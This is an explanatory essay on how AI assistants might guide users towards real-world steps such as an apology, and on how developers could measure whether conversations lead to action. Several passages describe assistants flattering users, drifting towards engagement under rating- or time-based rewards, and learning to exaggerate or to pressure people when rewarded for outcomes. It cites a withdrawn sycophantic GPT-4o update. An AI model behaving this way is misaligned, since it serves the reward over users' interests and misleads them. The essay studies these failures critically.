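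Cachia and colleagues, some of whom work for the app's maker, suspect that acting on these suggestions helped the students feel more connected. That would be preparation, but they did not report how many students paid the compliments. Their positive result doesn't contradict the lack of lasting benefit in the UK trial. The students who waited had no chatbot, while the UK comparison group had a pleasant conversation with one, so a benefit that comes from any friendly chat would appear only in the first comparison.

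The table sets out the main trials. Except where it says otherwise, the results rest on what participants reported about themselves.

| Study | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice from GPT-4o or a chat about hobbies; 2,302 people | Whether people followed the chatbot's advice within two to three weeks | 75.6% with personal advice, 59.5% after the hobby chat |
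| Schimpf and colleagues (five chatbots) | A form or four kinds of chatbot support; 543 people | Raters' scores for goals and plans; intention to act; no follow-up | Better goals and plans with guidance and feedback; lower intention with the full chatbot than with the form |
| Schimpf and colleagues (career coach) | AI coach, questionnaire or no support; 323 people analysed | Progress on chosen goals after two weeks | More than with no support; no reliable difference from the questionnaire |
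| Kim and colleagues | Guided or open reflection, without an AI conversation; 20 people | Number of planned actions tried over 15 days | About 1.2 more per five days with guidance, from about twice as many plans |
| Terblanche and colleagues | Human coach or scripted chatbot, each against its own comparison group; 327 people analysed | Success on two goals, multiplied by difficulty, over ten months | Higher scores with either coach than without one after six months |
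| Li and colleagues | Three levels of empathy in a chatbot coach; 13 people | Step counts over six weeks | Larger average rise with more empathy |
| Cachia and colleagues | AI well-being app or waiting list; 486 students | Well-being over six weeks; no measure of action | More positive feelings and belonging with the app |

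## How an assistant can lead a conversation towards a step

The procedure below combines techniques from research on obstacles, if-then plans and practice. No published trial appears to have tested the whole procedure, and some details, such as how many times to practise, are matters of judgement. An assistant should drop most of it unless the person wants to act.

1. Find out whether the person wants to be heard, to decide, to practise or to act.
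2. Ask how likely success seems, and why.
3. Ask what gets in the way.
4. Let the person write an if-then plan, and give feedback on it.
5. Practise only the part that is hard.
6. Take a first small step during the conversation, where possible.
7. End the conversation.
8. Ask later what happened, if the person has agreed to this.

### Finding out what the person wants

When Ruth tells an assistant "I was awful to my brother", she may want it to listen, help her decide whether to apologise, let her practise the apology, or help her make it this weekend. If the assistant guesses wrong, it may offer sympathy when she wanted a plan, or the reverse.

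Kim and colleagues based their study of regrets on a model in which people move from not considering a change to weighing it, preparing for it, acting and maintaining it. According to the model, help works best when it fits the person's stage. The researchers could recruit people who were already weighing a change and who rated their problem as at least moderately within their control, but an assistant has to ask users whether either is true.

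But asking every time would make the conversation feel like filling out a form. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of a question. Often the assistant should make a guess and state it. If Ruth writes "help me word a text to my brother", she has already said what she wants. She may change her mind after half an hour of talking, so the assistant can check again if she starts to sound ready to act.

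If the user only wants to be heard, the remaining steps don't apply. In conversations about mental health, OpenAI tells its models to help people feel heard instead of focusing on "fixing" the problem.

### Chances first, then the obstacle

People tend to commit more strongly after facing an obstacle if they expect to succeed, so the assistant needs to know what Ruth expects. It should ask how likely she is to manage to apologize if her brother answers, which she controls, and separately how likely he is to accept the apology, which she doesn't. It should also ask for her reasons, in case her estimates reflect her mood more than the facts.

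This step fails if the assistant supplies the answer. If Ruth asks whether he will forgive her, "of course he will" would be kind, but it would be a guess. In a similar case in the Model Spec, a user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. OpenAI classes the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a white lie that the assistant must not tell. The assistant should say it can't predict her response, and can offer to discuss how people rebuild trust.

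Ruth should identify the obstacle before making a plan, because a plan made too early may solve the wrong problem. An assistant can quickly suggest "ring him on Sunday at six", but setting a time won't help if she starts defending herself as soon as her brother sounds cold. She should first imagine the best thing about having apologised, and then what in her gets in the way. One obstacle is enough, since a list of eight would probably discourage her. The assistant shouldn't suggest the obstacle, because she may accept a plausible one out of politeness.

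The assistant should check what the user is afraid of before treating her fear as an obstacle. She can prepare for an awkward silence, but if she fears violence, that is a reason to stay away.

### Writing the plan

Ruth should write the plan herself. In Schimpf and colleagues' experiment with five chatbots, feedback improved people's plans, but ready-made examples did not. The feedback chatbot was instructed to ask about one missing detail at a time, offer no examples, and add nothing new when it summarised what the person had said.

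The software also divided the conversation into stages, and the model could move on only after the person had given what the current stage required. Schimpf and colleagues built it this way because language models tend to drift during long, structured conversations. Without these stages, a general-purpose assistant may start by discussing the obstacle and end up on an unrelated topic.

An assistant can also be too persistent, which may help explain why users of the full chatbot had weaker intentions to act. It seems sensible for an assistant to accept an imperfect plan after asking two questions about it.

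### When to stop practising

Ruth can already say hello to her brother. Practice should start at the moment she dreads, when he sounds cold and she has to answer. Because a simulated call can always start again, the assistant and Ruth should agree on some rules first:

- Set a limit, such as three attempts.
- Give feedback on one thing after each attempt.
- Vary the brother's reaction, so that she doesn't polish one reply to one line.
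- Stop early if she gets through the hard moment and says what she meant to say, however clumsily.
- If the scene upsets her, either continue it or end the practice. Don't restart it.
- Finish while the brother is still undecided, because a scene of forgiveness would turn practice into a pleasant fantasy.

If a user wants a fourth rehearsal, the assistant can ask what she hopes to learn from it. Not knowing what to say if the other person cries is a good reason to continue, but not feeling ready is a weaker one, and a smaller first step may then help more than another rehearsal. A limit of three rehearsals can be too strict, since someone who still opens with an excuse after the third may need one more. Someone who panics may need a therapist's help instead of more practice.

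### A first step, and then the end

Ruth can do some of the work before she closes the app. She could find her brother's new number or text him to ask whether he is free on Sunday. The text is particularly useful because he will then expect a call.

A small step can also become a substitute for action. Someone who owes an apology may feel she is making progress by choosing a card or perfecting a draft, yet be no closer to apologizing. A good first step removes an obstacle or makes it harder to back out. But if it is late and she is upset, she should choose a step she can undo, such as saving a draft to read in the morning.

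Ruth should take the step herself. OpenAI allows its models to advise a user on a difficult situation with a peer, but they may "in no circumstances" message the peer on their own initiative.

Once a user has a plan and has done what she can for now, the assistant should stop. Further conversation mostly gives her chances to reopen the decision. A common mistake is to end each reply with another offer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", including "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". Offering a second version may be welcome after a recipe, but after a plan to ring someone it invites more talk.

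An assistant must not abandon someone in distress when it ends a conversation. OpenAI says that in conversations about mental health, the assistant should "never change or quit the conversation". It can stop adding new questions and offers, but still answer if Ruth writes again.

If the assistant asks her later what happened, she has someone to report to and a chance to repair a plan that failed. The assistant should get her consent to the question, the day and what it will store, and should keep private details out of any notification others might see. "Did you ring, decide not to, or leave it for now?" is better than "How did it go?", which assumes that she rang. For tasks that an assistant carries out independently, OpenAI requires an agreed scope and a time after which it stops. The same approach would suit a follow-up, with one question on Monday and nothing more unless she asks.

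### The same evening, twice

In the pleasant version, Ruth tells an assistant late on Friday that she said something awful to her brother at dinner and they haven't spoken since. "That sounds so painful," the assistant replies. "It only hurts this much because you love him." She says she ought to apologise. "You will, when the time is right. Brothers and sisters find their way back. Shall I describe the two of you next summer?"

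The assistant describes a garden, burnt sausages and her brother laughing at an old joke. Ruth asks it to include the dog. It does, then offers to write the toast he will give on her birthday. An hour later she thanks it, gives the conversation the top rating and goes to bed feeling much better. She has not picked a day, does not know what she will say and has no step planned for the morning.

In the other version, she starts with the same sentence. The assistant replies, "That's clearly been weighing on you. Do you want to talk about it, or are you thinking of doing something?"

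"I want to say sorry," she writes. "I keep not doing it."

The assistant asks how likely she is to get the words out if he picks up, and how likely he is to take it well. "Eighty per cent for me, because I've managed it before," she writes. "For him, maybe half." It asks what would be best about having said it, and suggests she picture that for a minute. "Not dreading Christmas," she writes. Then it asks what in herself gets in the way. She answers, "He goes cold and I start explaining how tired I was."

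"What will you do when that happens? Try writing it as an if-then plan."

"If he goes cold, then I'll be nice."

"What would he hear you say?"

Ruth thinks about it and writes, "If he goes cold, then I'll say, 'I was wrong to say it.'" The assistant asks when she will ring him and what she will have just finished doing. She writes a second plan: "If I close the dishwasher after Sunday dinner, then I'll ring him."

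They practise only the cold "hello". On her first attempt, Ruth mentions how tired she was, and the assistant points it out. On her second, she says her sentence and doesn't fill the silence. The simulated brother says, "Right. OK," and the assistant ends the scene there.

"Is there anything you could do now to make Sunday easier?" the assistant asks. She texts her brother to ask whether she can ring him after dinner on Sunday, and tells the assistant she has sent the message. "Then that's enough for tonight," it says. "Would you like me to ask on Monday whether you rang? It's fine to say no." She says yes, and it wishes her good night.

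The second conversation is shorter and less enjoyable, and Ruth has to notice herself making an excuse. She supplies most of the content, including the estimates, the obstacle and both plans. She still might not ring on Sunday, and the first conversation might have calmed her enough to ring on Saturday morning. Only a comparison across many people could show which kind of conversation works better.

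### When no action is the right end

Suppose Daniel wants help with a third letter to an old friend who has stopped writing. The assistant asks what happened after the first two. He looks up her only reply, a kind note saying she wished him well but didn't want to be in touch. After rereading it, he decides not to write the third letter.

Daniel has made his decision, so the assistant should let the conversation end. His reason, her request, comes from the situation itself, which makes avoidance less likely. Asking what he could do instead would treat his decision as a failure, and any follow-up question would only bring the matter up again.

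The assistant also shouldn't make such a decision for the user. When a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, OpenAI rejects a reply that begins "Honestly? Yes" and prefers one that says only the user can decide and asks when things began to change.

### When action is unsafe or premature

Leila wants to visit her former husband tonight to apologise. He has told her that she owes him an apology, and last month he threatened her. The procedure could do serious harm here. If the assistant asked what inner obstacle was stopping her, she might say that she was scared, and they might write, "If I feel scared, then I will knock anyway," which would train her to ignore a warning.

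The assistant should instead say that visiting him could be dangerous, suggest that she stay away for now, and help her contact a domestic-violence service or someone she trusts. OpenAI tells its models to try to prevent imminent harm by suggesting precautions and acknowledging that they lack training, without judging the person. It considers an assistant to be overstepping if it says it is contacting the police for the user. In a post on users' well-being, Anthropic says that Claude should point people with thoughts of suicide or self-harm towards helplines, mental health professionals, or trusted friends and family.

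Action can also be premature when it endangers no one else. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants to fly to Iceland the next day. Suggesting a small first step, such as searching for flights, would be wrong because it would help the user act on what may be mania. OpenAI's preferred reply suggests resting and talking to a professional or someone close.

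In milder cases, a short delay is enough. If Ruth has written a furious message at midnight, she can plan, "If I still want to send this after breakfast, then I will send it." The plan keeps her from sending the message rashly or putting it off indefinitely.

### How far an assistant should steer

People disagree about whether an assistant should lead anyone towards a step. One view is that it should serve the wishes a person would endorse on reflection, even when these differ from what they ask for in the moment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies this standard to reliance on its assistant. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve.

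One argument for this view is that an assistant influences Ruth whatever it does. A comforting reply makes some next steps more likely, and so does a question about Sunday. If the assistant can't avoid influencing her, it might as well do so in favour of the wish she will still have on Monday. The philosopher Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, made a related point in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026): "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic."

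But the assistant has to guess what Ruth would endorse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows a user's full situation. A developer who values reconciliation could easily conclude that everyone, on reflection, wants to reconcile. The argument is much stronger when Ruth herself has said that she wants to.

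The opposing view is that pushing people to act is paternalistic and wears them out. Ruth is an adult, and the quarrel is hers. If a friend answered every complaint with a task, Ruth would soon complain to that friend less, and she might say she had made the call just to end the questions. The problem is worse with an assistant, because it could spread one company's idea of a good life to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not training its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. The company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

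This is a good argument against pushing, but a weaker one against asking. If Ruth says she wants to apologise and the assistant never mentions it again, it has ignored a choice she made. Avoiding the subject can also be paternalistic, if the assistant keeps soothing her because it assumes she can't cope with a hard question.

OpenAI's rule for requests that conflict with a person's longer-term goals is a reasonable compromise. The assistant should mention the conflict briefly, then respect the person's decision, "never becoming annoying, persistent, or argumentative". In OpenAI's example, a user demands a resignation letter for tomorrow after telling the assistant that saving for a home and having a stable income were priorities. The assistant mentions these priorities and suggests alternatives before drafting anything.

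If Ruth asks for the summer scene on a third evening, the assistant could say, "You told me you wanted to ring him. Would you still like the scene?" If she says yes, it should write the scene and not mention the call again that night.

That still leaves open whether Ruth's wish on a calm afternoon should outweigh her wish late at night. She can partly settle this in advance by telling the assistant, "If I ask for a nice scene before I've rung him, remind me once." The assistant is then steering her at her own request, and she can cancel that request whenever she likes.

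### What developers say they want

Both companies have published rules against encouraging dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties". It forbids the assistant to engage in a relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for relationships with others. Neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the rule. If a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand, the assistant may suggest telling the friends so, but it must not encourage the user to rely on "what you already have here with me" instead.

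The Model Spec also forbids models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. OpenAI describes this as a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". How this applies depends on what counts as beneficial. Ruth's hour with the summer scene was beneficial if enjoyment counts, but may not have been if she most wanted to ring her brother.

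OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since October 2025. According to its notes, the December 2025 update mainly added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 update covered teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises and being clear about what a model can do. OpenAI reported no change to the rules described here, but both updates included small edits that it did not list.

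In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and warns that products optimised for engagement can fail their users. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because they value the relationship, not out of compulsion. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic also warns Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants.

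Anthropic also says it wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off". The pleasant version of Ruth's evening would easily meet that standard, so it can't be the only standard.

These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Anthropic says much the same of Claude and its constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. Such tests can detect a reply that encourages isolation, but a model could pass all of them and Ruth might still not ring her brother.

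### Why rewards can favour pleasant talk

An assistant could drift towards pleasant conversation even if nobody at the company wanted this. Developers often train a model by having it write several replies, scoring them, and making replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from users, paid raters or a second model that predicts what people prefer. Scores based on ratings given at the end of a conversation reflect how Ruth felt on Friday night, but not what happened on Sunday.

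Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pleasant conversation earns an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 and leads 30 people in 100 to apologise. The other conversation earns 4.3 and leads 50 to apologise. Training on ratings alone would favour the first. A developer could add a term for follow-through:

reward = rating + *w* × share of people who follow through

The two conversations score the same when 4.6 + 0.3*w* = 4.3 + 0.5*w*, or *w* = 1.5. The second scores higher only if *w* is greater than 1.5, so a developer could measure follow-through and still give it too little weight to change the result.

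A reward for time spent would favour the pleasant version more strongly. If the pleasant conversation lasts an hour and the one that helps Ruth finish lasts fifteen minutes, the assistant gets only a quarter as much reward for helping her finish. It would get more by offering the birthday toast, suggesting a fifth rehearsal or leaving the plan slightly unfinished so that she came back. Companies can create the same pressure without training on time spent if they test two versions of a product and keep the one that people use for longer.

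Some evidence suggests that users give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

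The small walking study by Li and colleagues suggested, though, that ratings don't always favour warmth, so they can mislead a developer in either direction. Asking for ratings a week later might help, because by then Ruth would know whether she had made the call.

Rewarding an assistant when people act also has risks. An assistant rewarded for each apology would learn to press Daniel to send his third letter and Leila to knock on the door. It might also learn to steer people towards easy steps they were going to take anyway. It would be safer to reward a step only if the person had chosen it and still wanted it later, and to reward a well-founded decision not to act just as much.

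## How to measure whether a conversation led to action

A developer who wants to know whether conversations like Ruth's lead to apologies could measure seven things. They run roughly from the easiest to collect to the most informative:

1. Liking: does she rate the conversation highly?
2. Mood: does she feel better afterwards?
3. Stated intention: how strongly does she say she means to ring?
4. Plan quality: has she chosen a cue she will notice and a response she can begin at once?
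5. Reported action: does she later say she apologised?
6. Verified action: does anything besides her word show that she did?
7. Later gladness: some weeks on, is she glad of how she handled it?

Any of these can improve while the next one stays the same or gets worse.

### From liking to gladness

First-day ratings would have been misleading in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. People who discussed emotional topics liked their first conversation 3.9 points more, on a 100-point scale, than people who discussed politics. But over the whole month they rated their conversations as 4.3 points less helpful, and they finished with slightly worse emotional health.

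High ratings may also mean only that a conversation was easy. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

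In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, for instance because Claude scripted every message to a partner. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the risky ones received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users chose whether to leave a rating, so the sample may not be typical.

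Mood is also a poor guide to intention, because feeling less guilty can remove the reason to apologise. Mood and action can even move in opposite directions. In the UK advice trial, the advice groups felt slightly worse than the hobby group but more often reported acting on the chatbot's suggestions.

The strength of a person's intention may not match the quality of their plan. In the experiment with five chatbots, the version that produced some of the best plans left people with the weakest intentions. A strong intention may also not lead to action. In *#LetsUnlitterUK*, a campaign made people more willing to post messages against littering, but an exploratory analysis found no effect on what they posted.

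Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Dablander and colleagues argued that studies of interventions must measure behaviour. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Dablander et al* that changing behaviour is not the only valid goal, and that research on intentions lays a foundation for changing it. Intentions are easier to measure, so a developer could use them to choose which designs to test for effects on behaviour. But the developer might drop a design that helps people act if they rejected every one that weakened intentions.

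The list puts plan quality after intention because a plan shows what Ruth is going to do. Plan quality is not known to predict action better than intention does. In the meta-analysis *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, exercise correlated at 0.36 with action planning and 0.41 with intention.

People tend to overstate how much they have done. Wang and colleagues cite a review by Presseau and colleagues in which planning changed health behaviour by a *d* of 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured the behaviour objectively, and by 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported it themselves. The studies may have differed in other ways, but people who have just made a plan for a researcher have a reason to say they kept it.

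Even a verified action can be a mistake. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many of them regretted it. "It wasn't me," some wrote. A trial that counted sent messages would have recorded these messages as successes.

How glad people are about their choice is an imperfect measure because it depends partly on luck. Ruth could apologise well and still regret it because her brother responded cruelly. Averaging across groups evens out the luck, provided researchers ask everyone, including people who never rang. If they asked only those who apologised, they would be comparing different kinds of people, because the conversation affects who apologises.

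In Ruth's case, the main outcome should be whether she apologized, verified as far as decency allows. Asking whether she is glad she did it is a check on whether the apology was worth making. The earlier measures can help explain the result.

### A trial with five groups

Suppose researchers recruit adults who owe someone an apology and want to make it within two weeks. They exclude anyone for whom contact could be dangerous or whom the other person has asked to stay away. Each participant writes down who they want to apologise to and what for, and rates how likely they are to do it. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to one of five groups.

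| Group | What happens for 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| No conversation | The person spends the evening as usual |
| Neutral chat | The person talks with the assistant about a hobby |
| Success imagery | The assistant helps the person picture, in vivid detail, how good things are after the apology |
| Practice alone | The assistant plays the other person and gives feedback, but they make no plan |
| Contrasting with a plan | The person imagines the best result, then the obstacle in themselves, and writes an if-then plan |

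Two weeks later, the researchers ask everyone whether they have apologised, in person, by phone or in a message they sent. They ask again after three months, in case some conversations only delayed the apology.

All five groups need to get the same questions on the same days, because asking people about an apology can prompt them to make one. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people without an AI answered only a first and a last survey, while the others also answered one after every session and one every week. The extra surveys could explain part of any difference between the two.

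Different pairs of groups answer different questions.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does an evening with an assistant, whatever the topic, change how many people apologise? | Neutral chat and no conversation |
| Does picturing success replace the apology? | Success imagery and no conversation |
| Is the picture itself responsible? | Success imagery and neutral chat |
| Does practice make people more likely to apologise? | Practice alone and neutral chat |
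| Does contrasting with a plan? | Contrasting with a plan and neutral chat |
| Which of the two should an assistant offer first? | Contrasting with a plan and practice alone |

The second comparison tests whether the conversation replaces the apology. Suppose 30% of people apologise after imagining success with the assistant and 40% after no conversation. If the rate is also 30% after a neutral chat, imagining success didn't cause the drop. Perhaps any pleasant chat takes up the evening when people would have phoned to apologise.

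If the trial compared success imagery only with contrasting and planning, a result of 30% against 50% could mean that the imagery did harm, that contrasting and planning helped, or both. The trial as designed still can't separate the effect of contrasting from that of planning, which would take a sixth group.

Some people will decide not to apologise. The researchers should keep them in the count, because the conversation may have changed their minds, but record them separately from those who still mean to apologise. The researchers should also warn everyone at the start that some of the conversations may not help, and offer the planning exercise to all the groups after collecting the answers to the last question.

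### How many people it takes

Researchers usually recruit enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they care about, which they call 80% power. They also accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. A two-sided test looks for a fall as well as a rise, which this trial needs. For two groups with true rates *p*₀ and *p*₁, the number of people in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

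Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For a rise from 40% to 50%, the numerator is about 3.87 and the denominator is 0.01, so the trial needs about 387 people per group.

That assumes everyone reports accurately. Suppose 15% of those who did not apologise say they did, and 5% of those who did apologise fail to report it. In a group of 100 where 40 apologised, 47 would say they did: 38 truthfully and 9 falsely. Where 50 apologised, 55 would say so. The reported difference is 8 points instead of 10, so the trial needs about 612 people per group.

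In general, the difference shrinks like this:

visible difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real apologies that the measure detects, here 0.95. Specificity is the share of people who did not apologise that it correctly records as not apologising, here 0.85. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same problem in an imaginary drug trial where 80% of patients truly respond to one treatment and 40% to another. With the sensitivity and specificity above, the measured difference would be 32 percentage points instead of 40.

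Errors like these hide an effect if they are equally common in every group, but can create a false one if they are not. Suppose that 40% of people apologise in both groups, but those who made a plan with a friendly assistant are embarrassed to have dropped it, so 25% of those who did not act claim that they did. Their group reports 53% and the other 47%, a six-point difference even though both groups apologised at the same rate. Recruiting more people would make this false result look more certain.

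| Situation | Rates the researchers see | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| True rise from 40% to 50%, perfect reports | 40% and 50% | 387 |
| The same rise, with the misreporting above | 47% and 55% | 612 |
| The same again, with a stricter test to allow for four comparisons | 47% and 55% | 869 |
| True rise from 40% to 47%, with the misreporting above | 47% and 52.6% | 1,250 |

The third row is included because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. The last row uses the most cautious estimate of the effect of if-then plans. A trial with five groups would need more than 6,000 people under that estimate, so a first trial might sensibly use three groups: no conversation, neutral chat, and whichever conversation the developer most wants to know about.

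### Checking an apology without prying

Ruth's apology is private, and her brother never agreed to take part in a study. If a researcher called to ask him whether she had apologized, he might conclude that she did it because she was paid to take part.

Ruth could instead hold up her call list on a short video call, with names and messages covered, while the researcher notes a yes or a no and keeps no picture. Or a program on her phone could check whether she had contacted one number she chose in advance, and send back only the answer.

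In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach to privacy with a browser extension called BITE. It asks people to rate a conversation with an AI when it ends and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email. Participants' browsing history stays on their own computers unless they agree to share a stated period of it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues point out that such an event doesn't prove that the person acted, or that the conversation was the cause. In Ruth's case, a call to her brother might have been about the boiler instead of what she had rehearsed.

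A strict check also misses some real apologies, because one made in a kitchen leaves no trace on a phone. If it misses 30% of them and wrongly confirms one for 1% of people who didn't apologize, the trial needs about 717 people per group, more than it would with the unreliable reports. But participants who want to please the researcher can't easily influence the result.

Researchers should probably ask all participants whether they apologised and check a random sample of the answers, perhaps one in five from each group. The sample shows how often reports are wrong in each group, so the researchers can correct the totals. They should pay participants the same whether or not they apologised, and treat a refusal to be checked as missing information, not as a lie.

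### People who drop out

Someone who closes the chat after two minutes should still count in the group the computer assigned her to, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis. Otherwise, the planning group would include only people patient enough to finish a plan, who may also be more likely to make the phone call.

People who never answer the later question are harder to deal with. Suppose each group has 400 members. After neutral chat, 360 answer, and 144 of them (40%) have apologised. After contrasting with a plan, only 320 answer, and 160 of them (50%) have apologised.

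| How the researchers count people who did not answer | Neutral chat | Contrasting with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 40% | 50% |
| Assume that none of them apologised | 36% | 40% |
| Assume the worst for the plan | 46% | 40% |
| Assume the best for the plan | 36% | 60% |

The last two rows are extreme, but they show that the missing people could reverse the result. Statistical methods can narrow the range by using what is known about people from before they stopped answering. Ibrahim and colleagues used a method that assumes the recorded information accounts for who is missing. That would be a bold assumption here, because someone may stop answering out of shame that she didn't ring.

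Their trial also shows why the choice of comparison groups matters. In the AI groups, 15.7% of people did not complete all 12 sessions, while 10% of the group without an AI did not complete both surveys. The published test found no reliable difference in dropout (*p* = .36), but its figures are consistent with a comparison of only the three AI groups.

Preventing dropout works better than correcting for it. Luettgau and colleagues paid at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 for the follow-up, and few of their participants dropped out. Researchers studying whether people apologized could ask a single follow-up question that takes ten seconds to answer, then telephone a random sample of those who don't reply.

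### What graders and simulated users can show

A trial of this size is too slow and expensive to repeat for every change to an assistant. Between trials, developers can use a transcript grader, which is a second language model that reads a conversation and answers fixed questions about it:

- Did the assistant find out whether the person wanted to act?
- Did the person name an obstacle in themselves, or did the assistant supply it?
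- Does the plan contain a cue the person can notice and a response they can begin at once?
- Did the assistant stop once there was a plan, or make another offer?
- If the person decided against acting, did the assistant accept it?

Graders handle questions like these better than a broad one such as "was this good advice?", on which even experts differ. Luettgau and colleagues had professionals score chatbot replies for harm from 0 to 4. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the professionals reached only 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the subject. A grader trained on their scores separated safe replies from clearly harmful ones with 96% accuracy, but chose the exact score with 70% accuracy. The researchers had removed roughly 400 of the 6,700 replies, mostly ones the experts had scored very differently. A developer who reports a grader's accuracy should therefore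 say how many hard cases were left in.

Expert predictions, like software predictions, can't show whether advice led to action. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, ranked replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular comments on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The gap was wider when they judged likely long-term benefit. The study didn't measure whether anyone who read the advice became more disciplined.

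To produce transcripts without recruiting people, developers often have a language model play the user. This is useful for finding obvious faults, such as an assistant that never stops making offers. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people, found that simulations overstated the assistant's performance, because it completed more tasks with simulated customers than with real ones. On an index of how closely users resembled real people, the best simulation scored 76.0 out of 100, while real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulated ones in writing and coding tasks.

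A simulated Ruth can't show whether a conversation led to action, even if it imitates her typing perfectly, because it has no phone and no brother. If a developer asks it two weeks later whether the call happened, the model's answer will only be a guess about what people like Ruth do.

So developers have to check graders against real outcomes. They could grade the transcripts from the five-group trial without knowing who apologised, then see whether higher scores went with more apologies. But determined people probably write better plans and also ring more often, so the score could predict apologies even if the plans didn't cause them. A stronger test would be to randomly assign people to several versions of the assistant and see whether the versions with higher scores also led to more apologies. Developers would need to repeat this test from time to time, since a score that worked for one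 model may not work for its successor.

Graders can also help measure the outcome by sorting written replies such as "I rang but he didn't pick up". Their mistakes reduce the trial's power, just as misreporting does. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* calculated this effect for a trial in which software searched medical notes for conversations about patients' goals. With 2,512 patients and no software errors, the trial could detect a difference as small as 5.4 points. If the software's sensitivity and specificity were only 80%, the smallest detectable difference would still be under 10 points.

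### Training on what happened later

Scores given at the end of a conversation can push an assistant towards pleasant talk. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains this as an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to maximise it. A shopper who rates a chatbot before her new television arrives can base her rating only on what she expects, and the chatbot can raise her expectations by exaggerating.

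Their remedy is to collect the score after the outcome, using a simulated one to save time:

1. The chatbot advises a simulated shopper, who decides whether to buy.
2. A language model plays out the result, based on what the product is really like and not on what the chatbot claimed.
3. An evaluator sees the result and only then scores the conversation.

Exaggerating no longer helps the chatbot, because it can't change the second step. Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot this way and another on immediate scores, then had 200 people each use one of the two to shop for imaginary products.

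| Measure | Immediate scores | Scores with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returning the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

The method works better for buying a television than for making an apology. The simulation can look up whether a screen has the right resolution, but nobody knows whether Ruth will ring. A simulated Ruth would ring as often as the model predicts such people do, and the assistant would be trained to fit that prediction. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages will need other forms of hindsight.

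*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a real user's next message as hindsight. If someone asks for a yes or no and then complains about getting a sentence, the model recalculates how likely each word of its answer would have been given the complaint, and training makes the unsuitable words less likely. This works for mistakes that a user notices during the chat, but Ruth noticed nothing wrong with the scene of next summer and thanked the assistant for it.

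For her, the feedback has to come from real life, days later. In a two-week test of BITE, eight people had 182 recorded conversations and rated 71 of them a second time. Their trust in the AI's answers changed (*p* = .045), mostly downwards, often after they had checked the answers elsewhere. The test shows that developers can collect delayed ratings, but with so few people and several qualities to rate, it doesn't show how such ratings usually change.

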